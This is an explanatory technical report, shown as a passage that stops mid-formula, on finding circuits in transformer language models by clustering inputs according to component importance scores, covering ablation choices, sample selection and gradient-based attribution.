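# Finding circuits in transformers by clustering inputs according to the components they use

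## What the method does and why inputs are clustered

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. For language models, much of this research is circuit discovery, the search for a small set of a model's internal parts, and of connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. Researchers usually pick the behaviour first and then look for the parts. This method instead measures how much every part of the model mattered to its prediction on each of a large number of inputs, then groups the inputs with similar measurements. Each group is a candidate for a mechanism, because the model may compute its answer in the same way on all the inputs in the group. But the inputs may only share some wording or the same answer, or a quirk of the measurement may make them look alike, and most of the difficulty of the method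 is in telling these cases apart.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this process in terms that circuit researchers still use. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token there. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer,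 the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The head is said to "attend" to the positions with large weights. The MLP block consists of many simple units called neurons and processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12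 MLP blocks.

Because the outputs add up, a researcher can remove one head's contribution from the sum and leave the others in place. Each part's output also stays in the stream, so it can act directly on any later part. Here, "component" means any part that a researcher can score or remove separately: a head, an MLP block, a connection between two of them, or a learned feature of the kind described below.

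The standard measure of a prediction's error is the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.71 nats for a token with probability 0.49, 0.1 nats for one with probability 0.905, and zero for one with probability 1. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, each of which gives the rate at which the loss would change if one number inside the model changed slightly. Those numbers can be the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training, or its activations, which are the values its components produce on a particular input. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, so gradients can stand in for thousands of separate experiments while requiring little computation.

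### Circuits and ablation

A transformer can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a small subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a logit 3.56 higher on average. A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

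Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The core of the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

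The evidence for an account like this comes largely from ablation, which means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value to see what changes. The value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on some other input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They switched to averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which removes the information about who appears twice but keeps the sentence structure. They also found "backup" name movers, heads that take over the copying only after the regular name movers are ablated. So a component can matter a good deal in normal operation even if removing it does little damage.

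Heads and neurons have another drawback, which is that many of them take part in several unrelated computations. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an activation **x** becomes

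**x** = **b** + *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + **ε**

Each **v** is a feature, which is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current input. **b** is a constant, and **ε** is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the total strength of the features, so nearly all the *f* are zero on any one input. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. Crowdworkers rated the features easier to interpret than neurons. But **ε** still accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance, so the researchers keep the error terms in their circuits as separate components.

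### Starting from a task

Finding a circuit usually begins with a researcher choosing a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure and automates its most laborious part with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher chooses a behaviour, writes a dataset of prompts that elicit it, picks a metric for how strongly the model shows it, and pairs each prompt with a corrupted version in which the behaviour does not occur. ACDC then works through the graph from output to input. At each connection, it substitutes the value from the corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones, averaged over the dataset. If the substitution adds less than a threshold τ to this shift, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. One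 test task asks GPT-2 small to finish "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections for this task, all of which earlier manual work had identified. It is worse at finding components that push against the right answer, and its results vary with the metric and the threshold.

A routine of this kind can only explain behaviours that somebody has already noticed, because nobody builds a dataset for a mechanism they don't suspect. Marks and colleagues complained that a family of earlier methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer", because they need curated data that isolates the behaviour. The same is true of ACDC. Conmy and colleagues gave a practical reason for this restriction, which was that researchers had reverse-engineered some small models on all of their training inputs, but doing so for language models was intractable.

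The averaging causes a different problem. If half the prompts in a dataset use one mechanism and half use another, the averaged scores will identify the components of both, and the result will look like a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by deliberately mixing tasks. One of their pairs, in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combined addition with entity binding (recalling which object a prompt placed in which box). They measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone matches the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component ablated. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks appear to use different mechanisms. Yet a circuit found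 on a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher could not tell from those two scores that the circuit is a composite, but could tell by comparing its connections with those of the separate circuits. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

The practical concern is that inputs from a single task may also use different mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of single tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. The 86 pairs are hard to interpret because one mechanism could contain the other, so the firm evidence for different mechanisms comes from the 7. In *Finding Interpretable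 Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence for IOI, where circuits traced one prompt at a time form distinct clusters.

How much an average hides differences between inputs also depends on the size of the components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs per task, on six tasks and five models, by keeping the top 10% of components. The median share of an input's circuit made up of components that recur in at least half of the inputs was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% for individual neurons. At the coarse level, the average therefore seems to represent most inputs well. But it may not be specific to the task, because with the same scoring method the circuits of two different tasks also shared, on average, over half of the components found in either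 one.

### Inputs as rows, components as columns

The method avoids both limits by keeping the individual scores that averaging throws away. An importance score measures how much one component matters to one prediction on one input. The scores of all the components on that input form its importance vector. Stacking the vectors gives a table with inputs as rows and components as columns. Here is a small example with invented numbers.

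| Input | Head A | Head B | MLP C | MLP D | MLP E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, the bottle | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Anna and Tom, the book | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 + 50 = | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 + 30 = | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The straight-line distance between the two name sentences is 0.22, as is the distance between the two sums, while the first sentence is 1.48 from the first sum. Clustering the rows therefore splits the inputs into names and sums without needing those labels. Averaging within each group then gives a circuit of A, B and E for the names and C, D and E for the sums. A researcher who saw only the bottom row and kept everything above 0.3 would instead report one circuit with five components.

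Clustering the columns of the same table instead groups components by the inputs on which they matter. In the example, this puts A with B and C with D, and leaves E by itself because it matters everywhere. None of these three groups contains all the components behind either kind of input. Column clustering finds components that work together. This report is about clustering rows, which finds inputs that the model treats alike.

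People often confuse clustering inputs with clustering components, and the literature makes this easy. The following three papers all cluster components (the columns). *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) ran 50,000 documents through the model Gemma-2-2b and grouped about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features by which of them were active in the same stretches of 256 tokens. Splitting the features into two groups gave one for code and mathematics and another for English prose, which can look like a sorting of texts. The grouping also relies on whether features are active, which is not the same as whether they are important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into small additive pieces and offers a procedure for merging pieces that the model uses together, although it found most pieces interpretable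 without merging. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing circuits automatically, groups features into "supernodes" by their attribution profiles, which record what influences each feature and what it influences.

### The five steps

Row clustering for language models goes back to Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, who grouped next-token predictions by the similarity of their gradients, so that the columns of their table were the model's parameters. Later versions differ in what they put in the columns and how they compute the entries, but the procedure has the same outline:

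1. Choose the inputs, and on each one the prediction to explain.
2. Score how much each component matters to that prediction, which gives one importance vector per input.
3. Cluster the vectors, so that inputs on which similar components matter fall into the same input cluster.
4. Split each cluster by clustering again inside it, in case a broad group contains several finer mechanisms.
5. Test whether the inputs in a cluster really depend on a common mechanism, for instance by ablating the components they share and comparing the damage with that from a random set of the same size.

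The last step has to guard against grouping inputs whose vectors are similar only because the inputs end in the same token, or because a few components, like E in the table, score highly on every input. It also has to guard against separating inputs that the model processes the same way despite their different vectors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises this second possibility for a single task, where changing only how common the prompts' tokens are might change the circuit that a researcher finds without any functional difference.

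## Choosing the inputs and the predictions to explain

A language model predicts a token at every position in a text, so it makes about 1,000 predictions on a 1,000-token article, and neighbouring predictions may have little in common. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to Mary", "store" is a common continuation of "went to the", while the final "Mary" depends on who else the sentence has named. Each item to be clustered is therefore one token predicted in one context, which Michaud and colleagues call a sample. A cluster can include samples from both a contract and a children's story without including every sample from either.

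How the model splits text into tokens also affects what counts as one prediction. Rai and colleagues restricted their addition problems to numbers that form a single token, because an answer spread over two tokens takes two predictions. They tested only Llama-3.1 on addition because its tokenizer keeps most two- and three-digit numbers whole, while those of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B do not.

If the model doesn't use a mechanism on any input in the sample, no cluster will show it. If the model uses it on only one or two inputs, the clustering algorithm will probably put them in another group.

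### Selection rules

Three of the studies that cluster inputs chose them as follows.

| | Michaud and colleagues | Marks and colleagues | Franco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The Pile | The Pile | IOI sentence templates |
| Number of inputs | 10,000 | 8,192 or 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Kept if | loss under 0.1 nats | loss under 0.1 or 0.3 nats | the model predicts the right name |
| Left out | repeats of an earlier three-token sequence | repeats of an earlier two-token sequence | no further exclusions |

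The Pile is a public 800-gigabyte collection of varied text. The two cutoffs correspond to probabilities of 0.905 and 0.74 for the actual next token. If this token meets either cutoff, it must be the model's most likely prediction, because only one token can have a probability above one half.

Michaud and colleagues gave two reasons for their cutoff. Researchers cannot group predictions by mechanism if the model has no mechanism for getting them right. They also suspected that predictions with very low loss are more likely to depend on a single mechanism.

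The exclusions remove predictions that a model can make by induction, which means continuing a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Once an article has mentioned "Mrs Hill", the model can confidently predict "Hill" the next time it reads "Mrs". Such predictions are common among the low-loss ones, and Michaud and colleagues' method had trouble clustering them in early experiments. They dropped a sample if its last three tokens, including the predicted one, had already occurred together in the context. Marks and colleagues dropped a sample if just the last two had occurred together, which removes more samples. If an article contains "saw Mrs Hill" and later "told Mrs Hill", the three-token rule keeps the second "Hill" but the two-token rule drops it.

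Both rules are based only on the text, not on how the model processes it. The two-token rule drops the second "United States" in a document, although the model may not need the first one to predict "States". It keeps the "4" in "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter 4" because "Chapter 4" is new, even though Marks and colleagues found induction features in their circuit for continuing such sequences.

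Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts for the IOI task. They wrote 15 wordings, put each into two name orders, and filled in names, places and objects to make 100 examples of every combination. The orders are ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave … to Mary") and BABA ("John and Mary … John gave … to Mary"), where A is the person who receives and B is the person who gives. Each order has 1,500 prompts and each wording has 200. Some pairs of wordings are nearly identical, which makes them useful for changing the text without changing the task. One pair differs only in opening with "Then" or "Afterwards", and another only in whether the two people were "working at" or "commuting to" a place.

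Franco and colleagues traced a circuit only when the model predicted the right name, which is a weaker condition than Michaud and colleagues' loss cutoff. A sentence that ends in "gave the bottle to" could continue with "her" or "the", so a model can rank "Mary" first and still give it a probability well under the 0.905 that the cutoff requires. Many IOI sentences may therefore miss the cutoff, in which case a sample of confident predictions would contain few uses of the best-known circuit in the field.

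Rai and colleagues applied a similar condition to whole tasks, because they considered a circuit meaningful only for something the model does reliably. They left out GPT-2 small on addition because it got every problem wrong. But their cutoff was loose, since they kept Qwen2.5-7B on continuing a repeated list of names, where its accuracy was between 52% and 66%, and dropped GPT-2 small on entity binding, where its best score was 55%.

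### Monogenic and polygenic predictions

Geneticists call a trait monogenic if it depends on one gene, as cystic fibrosis does, and polygenic if many genes contribute. By analogy, Michaud and colleagues call a prediction monogenic if it depends on a single mechanism and polygenic if several separate mechanisms contribute to it.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" proposes that models learn skills in discrete units, called quanta, and that larger models learn more of them. The loss on a monogenic token, which depends on one quantum, should then drop once, at the size where models learn that quantum. The loss on a polygenic token, which depends on several quanta, should fall in several steps. The paper compares losses on about 10 million tokens, token by token, across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). The loss on some tokens fell abruptly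 at one size, but more typically it improved at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

This inference depends on the theory. Gradual improvement could also mean that models do not learn in discrete units, or that larger models solve the same problem differently. Michaud and colleagues trained only one model of each size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise.

Newer evidence gives a different picture of the curves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted each token's loss with a single S-shaped drop:

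loss(*a*) ≈ *L* + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(*a* − τ))], where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *a* is the training step, the amount of data or the size of the model. *L* is the loss after the drop, Δ is the height of the drop, λ is its steepness and τ is its midpoint. They tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 billion training tokens, then repeated the analysis on 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 with different model sizes. Individual losses typically stayed flat, fell over a short interval and flattened out again. In three runs with different random seeds, the losses on the example tokens they show dropped at similar times, so the drops are less likely to be noise.

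This does not show that most predictions are monogenic, however. A single S-curve can represent only one drop, so a token that improved twice would get one wide curve. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to extract the dominant event. Several mechanisms could also develop at about the same time. Loss curves are indirect evidence because they record when a prediction improved, not what the trained model computes.

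*Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts about a subject, looked inside the model instead. It found several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. None was sufficient alone, and their sum was much more robust than any one of them. This is a clear case of a polygenic prediction, and it weakens the second reason for a loss cutoff. A model may be very confident because several mechanisms promote the same answer.

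Skills may also depend on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory of quanta for treating skills as independent contributions that add up, and Michaud and colleagues concede that a hierarchy might be more realistic. If advanced skills build on simpler ones, few predictions will be strictly monogenic.

This matters because the usual clustering methods put each input in exactly one cluster. Suppose that one mechanism uses components A and B, another uses C and D, and their importance scores simply add. An input that uses only the first mechanism has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0), and one that uses only the second has (0, 0, 1, 1). An input that relies 80% on the first has (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which is 0.4 from the first vector and 1.6 from the second, so its assignment is clear. An even mixture has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and is exactly 1 from both, so small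 errors in the scores determine its cluster. If there are many even mixtures, they may form their own cluster, which a researcher could mistake for a third mechanism. Assigning each input to one cluster makes sense only to the extent that one mechanism dominates. Michaud and colleagues call their assumption that the tokens are monogenic "likely unrealistic".

### How the sample shapes the clusters

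A loss cutoff removes the model's mistakes, some of which have their own mechanisms. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran et al., 2025) studied why models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters fail to balance parentheses in code. Some components reliably promoted the right token, others promoted wrong ones, and errors occurred when the faulty components outweighed the reliable ones. A sample of correct predictions contains only cases where the reliable components outweighed the faulty ones. The faulty components may still appear in it with negative scores, but the sample has no failures for comparison.

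The cutoff also removes predictions where uncertainty is reasonable. After "She opened the", a good model spreads its probability over "door", "window", "box" and other words, so even the most likely continuation has a loss above 0.1 nats. The number of such predictions in a sample depends on how predictable the text is as well as on what the model can do. In Michaud and colleagues' data, losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. Some of those tokens are probably unpredictable for any model, but a sample of confident predictions provides no information about the rest.

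Duplicate text causes a different problem. Michaud and colleagues also clustered 10,000 predictions of TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a", which is how many of the stories begin. If two contexts are identical from the first token, so are all the activations and gradients, and the two samples will have the same vector even if the network is untrained. Keeping only one copy of each context would prevent this, but passages that differ in a word or two, such as licence notices, would remain.

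Rare mechanisms need large samples. If a mechanism is used with probability *p* on each token, a random sample of *n* tokens contains *np* uses of it on average. For a mechanism used once in 5,000 tokens, the sample size needed to expect 20 examples is

*n* = 20 / (1/5,000) = 100,000

The actual number varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about √20 ≈ 4.5. A researcher needs about 140,000 tokens to be 95% sure of getting at least 20 examples. A sample of 10,000 tokens would contain two examples on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. If the researcher also filters by loss, and only half of the mechanism's uses pass the cutoff, they have to search 200,000 tokens to expect 20 that do.

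One use in 5,000 tokens may not be unusual. Michaud and colleagues' theory assumes that the *k*-th most common skill is used with frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), and they estimated α at 0.083 from the Pythia models. On these assumptions, a skill used once in 5,000 tokens is about the 250th most common, and roughly 60% of predictions depend on rarer skills, including some that a small model has not learned. These figures are rough, since the theory also treats every prediction as monogenic. But if frequencies fall off anywhere near this slowly, samples of 10,000 miss much of what a model can do.

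Marks and colleagues increased the number of samples to 100,000 for one version of their method. They had to change the clustering algorithm because the one they used elsewhere compares every pair of samples, and 100,000 samples make about 5 billion pairs.

### Ordinary text and built prompts

The main advantage of ordinary text is that it can trigger mechanisms nobody thought to look for. It also gives some idea of how often the model uses each one, which a balanced set like that of Franco and colleagues cannot, since the researchers chose how many prompts of each kind to write. But ordinary text has no labels for the mechanisms involved, so there is no known correct grouping to check the clusters against.

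Researchers who build their own prompts have at least partial labels to check the clusters against. Rai and colleagues used 32 task variants that differ in complexity (such as the number of people), syntax (active or passive) or domain (names or letters). They compared variants meant to differ in only one of these ways. Where possible, they also kept the answer the same across the addition variants, so "10 + 50 =" and "10 + 30 + 20 =" both give 60. If a clustering algorithm separates those two prompts, the cause cannot be a difference in output. For the clustering experiments, they mixed variants or tasks into sets of 1,000 prompts, hid the labels from the algorithm, and compared its clusters with random splits of the same data.

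Testing the method on data with known subtasks can expose errors that would go unnoticed in ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies fell off with rank as a power law with exponent 1.4. They then clustered 10,000 inputs that the network had solved. Inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.1 instead of 1.4. Cluster sizes in ordinary text are therefore only a rough guide to how often a model uses a mechanism.

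Labels can also be misleading, because they describe what the researcher meant to vary. Rai and colleagues describe their passive IOI prompts as changing the grammar while preserving who gives and who receives. But Mary receives the drink in "John gave a drink to Mary" and gives it in "John was given a drink by Mary". If active and passive prompts fall into different clusters, the reason could be the grammar or the reversed roles.

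## Scoring how much each component matters on one input

Suppose a component produces the activation *a* on an input *x*, and let *m* be some measure of the model's output, such as the log-probability of the token that came next. If an ablation puts the replacement value *r* in place of *a*, the importance score is the change in *m*:

*s*(*x*) = *m*(*x*, with *r* in place of *a*) − *m*(*x*)

Marks and colleagues call this the indirect effect. If *m* is a log-probability, a component that helps the prediction has a negative score, although many researchers reverse the sign so that helpful components have positive scores. The definition does not specify *m* or *r*, and different choices can produce different importance vectors, and so different clusters, from the same model and inputs.

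### The output measure

Take an IOI sentence that should end in "Mary", with invented numbers. The model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70 and "John" 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.28 over words such as "her" and "the". Component A adds 1 to the logits of both names, because a name is likely at this point. Component B lowers the logit of "John" by 2, because John has already occurred twice. Ablating each one has these effects:

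| Output measure | Ablating A | Ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.39 | −0.12 |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 0 | −2 |

By log-probability, A matters more than B, and by logit difference, A does not matter at all. The log-probability of the right token rises with anything that makes the token more likely, so it mixes the choice between the names with the prediction that a name comes next. It also gives B a low score, because "John" is improbable even without B. The logit difference isolates the choice between the two candidates, but misses every component that promotes both equally. It also requires a wrong candidate, which is obvious in an IOI sentence but not in ordinary text. After "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", the competitor to "4" could be "3", "5" or "One". The log-probability of the actual next token is therefore the practical choice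 for ordinary text.

The total loss over a passage is less useful for clustering because it sums the loss over many predictions, so a component's effects on different tokens can cancel. A component that lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on one token and raises it by 0.5 nats on another has a score of zero. Some researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the full output distributions before and after the ablation. It is zero if no probability changes and positive otherwise. This method doesn't require knowing the correct token, but it gives both helpful and harmful components positive scores.

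To put different inputs on a common scale, a researcher can divide each score by the change in *m* when the whole input is corrupted. On a single input, this divisor may be tiny. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice test, where *m* is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on one question and −0.16 on its corrupted version. By this measure, a circuit that scored 0.10 recovered 215% of the model's performance, even though the model gave the right option a lower probability than the wrong ones had on average, and the circuit gave it a higher one.

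### The replacement value

With *r* = 0, the score measures what happens if the component adds nothing to the residual stream. Zero is a natural value for a sparse autoencoder feature, which is inactive on most inputs, and Marks and colleagues use it whenever an input has no matched partner. Zero suits attention heads less well and gave noisy results in the original IOI study.

Replacing an activation with its mean removes only what distinguishes the input from the inputs averaged, so the score depends on which inputs those are. The mean over IOI sentences still carries the information that somebody is about to receive something. A head that supplies only this information will score near zero with that mean, but may score highly with a mean over ordinary text. For a sample of mixed text, the mean over ordinary text is usually better, because the clusters should also reflect differences between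 kinds of text.

A third option is to replace the component's value with its value on another input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the score shows whether the component carries that difference. Such pairs are hard to construct for ordinary text. A randomly chosen input is always available, but the replacement then adds information from that input to the computation.

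Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the input. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may contradict what other components have written. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

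*a*\* = the value of *r* that minimises the average of *L*(ablated output, original output)

Here *L* measures how far the two outputs differ, and the average is over a set of inputs. Gradient descent finds the constant *a*\*, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less average damage than *a*\*, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any damage beyond that of *a*\* must therefore come from spoofing.

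Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences:

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-input scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched input | 88.9% | 1 |

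So for the median component, spoofing caused about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The correlations matter more for clustering, because multiplying every component's score by the same factor wouldn't change the pattern in each importance vector. With a correlation of 0.590, zero ablation ranks the components quite differently from matched inputs.

However, optimal ablation does not transfer directly to single inputs. If a researcher fitted the constant to one input, the best value would be the component's own activation, and every score would be zero. The constant has to be fitted to a larger set of inputs and then used for every input in that set. As with the mean, if the set covers only one task, the scores can miss components that contribute the same amount throughout the task.

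Cluster resampling takes replacement values from similar training inputs instead of using a single constant. The researcher keeps a few sparse autoencoder features unchanged, finds the training tokens where those features have the most similar values, and replaces all the other features with their values from these tokens. If the output barely changes, the other features added little beyond what the kept ones already implied. The "clusters" in the name are these groups of similar tokens, which are unrelated to the input clusters that the rest of the method is used to find.

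Cluster resampling roughly halved circuit size in a trial on a 216,000-parameter model trained on Shakespeare. In one example, a circuit of 20 features kept the KL divergence at 0.20 per layer, while zero ablation needed 59 features for 0.18. Drawing values from random inputs never reached the target of 0.25. The comparison used sequences of only three characters. Cluster resampling is slow because it searches stored activations for the entire training set, and it gives low scores to features that duplicate others. Those low scores make circuits easier to read, but an importance vector should perhaps include the duplicates.

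### Estimating ablations from gradients

The gradient approximation avoids a separate run for each component by treating *m* as a straight line near the current activation:

*m*(*r*) ≈ *m*(*a*) + ∇*m*(*a*) · (*r* − *a*)

Moving *m*(*a*) to the left-hand side gives the estimated score:

*s* ≈ ∇*m*(*a*) · (*r* − *a*)

Activations are usually lists of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Three passes are enough to score all components. A forward pass on the original input gives *a* for every component, a forward pass on the other input gives *r*, and a backward pass gives the gradients. Researchers call this method attribution patching, or edge attribution patching (EAP) if the components are connections.

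The estimate is poor where *m* bends. Suppose a component has a single activation *a* and its effect levels off as *a* grows:

*m*(*a*) = 1 − e^(−3*a*)

Ablating the component by changing *a* from 1 to 0 lowers *m* from 0.95 to 0. The slope of *m* is 3e^(−3*a*), which is only 0.15 at *a* = 1, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, less than a sixth of the true value. The component is saturated, meaning that a slight change in its activation has little effect even though removing it has a large one.

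The error also varies between inputs. On another input, where *a* = 0.5, the true score is 0.78 and the estimate is 0.33. The component matters slightly less on this input, but its estimated score is more than twice as high. A clustering algorithm could separate the two inputs because of this error alone.

Integrated gradients correct the error by averaging the gradient along the straight line from *r* to *a*:

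*s* = (*r* − *a*) · ∫₀¹ ∇*m*(*r* + α(*a* − *r*)) dα

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 1 is

∫₀¹ 3e^(−3α) dα = 1 − e^(−3) = 0.95

which is exactly the cost of the ablation. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a few points. Marks and colleagues use ten, beginning at the replacement value, which would give 1.10 in this example. Ten points at the midpoints of the intervals would give 0.947.

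The formula is exact only if the component under study moves along the line while everything before it stays fixed. A component and a later one that depends on it therefore need separate passes, so the compute required grows with the depth of the model as well as the number of points. EAP-IG, a popular variant that needs less compute, moves the token embeddings from one input to the other, which changes every component at once. It still samples gradients away from the saturated point, but even with infinitely many points, a component's score may not match the effect of ablating that component.

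Marks and colleagues found that the simple gradient estimate was accurate for sparse autoencoder features except in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where it was too low. Integrated gradients improved those scores considerably. Neither the simple estimate nor evaluating the gradient at a few more points will help if the gradient is zero for another reason. For instance, the KL divergence from the model's original output is at its minimum before any ablation, so its gradient there is zero and the simple estimate is zero for every component.

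### Active components and important ones

Listing a model's activations is the way to record what it does on an input that takes the least compute, and it needs no output measure. But a component can be active without being important. If a feature has an activation of 5 and the gradient of *m* with respect to it is 0.01, setting it to zero changes *m* by about 0.05. For a feature with an activation of 0.2 and a gradient of 3, the change is about 0.6. Clustering activations would give far more weight to the first feature, so it might group texts by subject even when the model predicts their next tokens in different ways.

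Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested this by ablating features. A score based on a feature's paths to the output predicted the effect on the output significantly better than the strength of the feature's activation did. They also describe the reverse case, where a feature matters because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about something the model knows. The "can't answer" features then have zero activation, so zero ablation gives them a score of zero. They get a nonzero score only if *r* comes from an input on which they are active, such as a question about an invented person.

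Michaud and colleagues clustered parameter gradients, which reflect both activity and effect on the loss. Suppose a weight matrix *W* maps *u* to *y* = *Wu* at one position, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight *W*ᵢⱼ is *g*ᵢ*u*ⱼ, which is large only if the input *u*ⱼ is active and the output *y*ᵢ affects the loss. Multiplying each derivative by its weight and summing the products gives *g* · *y*, which is the gradient estimate for zero ablation with the sign reversed. Parameter gradients therefore provide a more detailed form of that estimate, but they have millions of columns that are hard to assign to components.

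The size of the gradients also depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives the right token probability *p*, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is *p* − 1, which is −0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and −0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Even if the model makes both predictions in the same way, and the gradients point in the same direction, their lengths can differ tenfold, so the distance measure has to account for this.

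### Splitting activations and counting codes

Contextual decomposition follows a component's contribution forward through the model without ablating anything. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that splits a head's output into a relevant part β, its deviation from the mean, and an irrelevant part γ, the mean. Each later operation has a rule for splitting its own output. A matrix can be applied to each part separately, because *W*(β + γ) = *W*β + *W*γ. Products are harder to split because they contain terms that mix relevant and irrelevant parts. For example, if a query of 2 + 1 is multiplied by a key of 3 + 1, with the relevant part first in each sum, the product is 12. The rule counts only 2 × 3 = 6 as relevant and assigns the rest, including the mixed terms 2 × 1 and 1 × 3, to the irrelevant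 part. This rule is a convention, and another reasonable one would give different scores.

The relevance of a source *s* to later components *t* is the size of the relevant part relative to the irrelevant one, added up over the targets:
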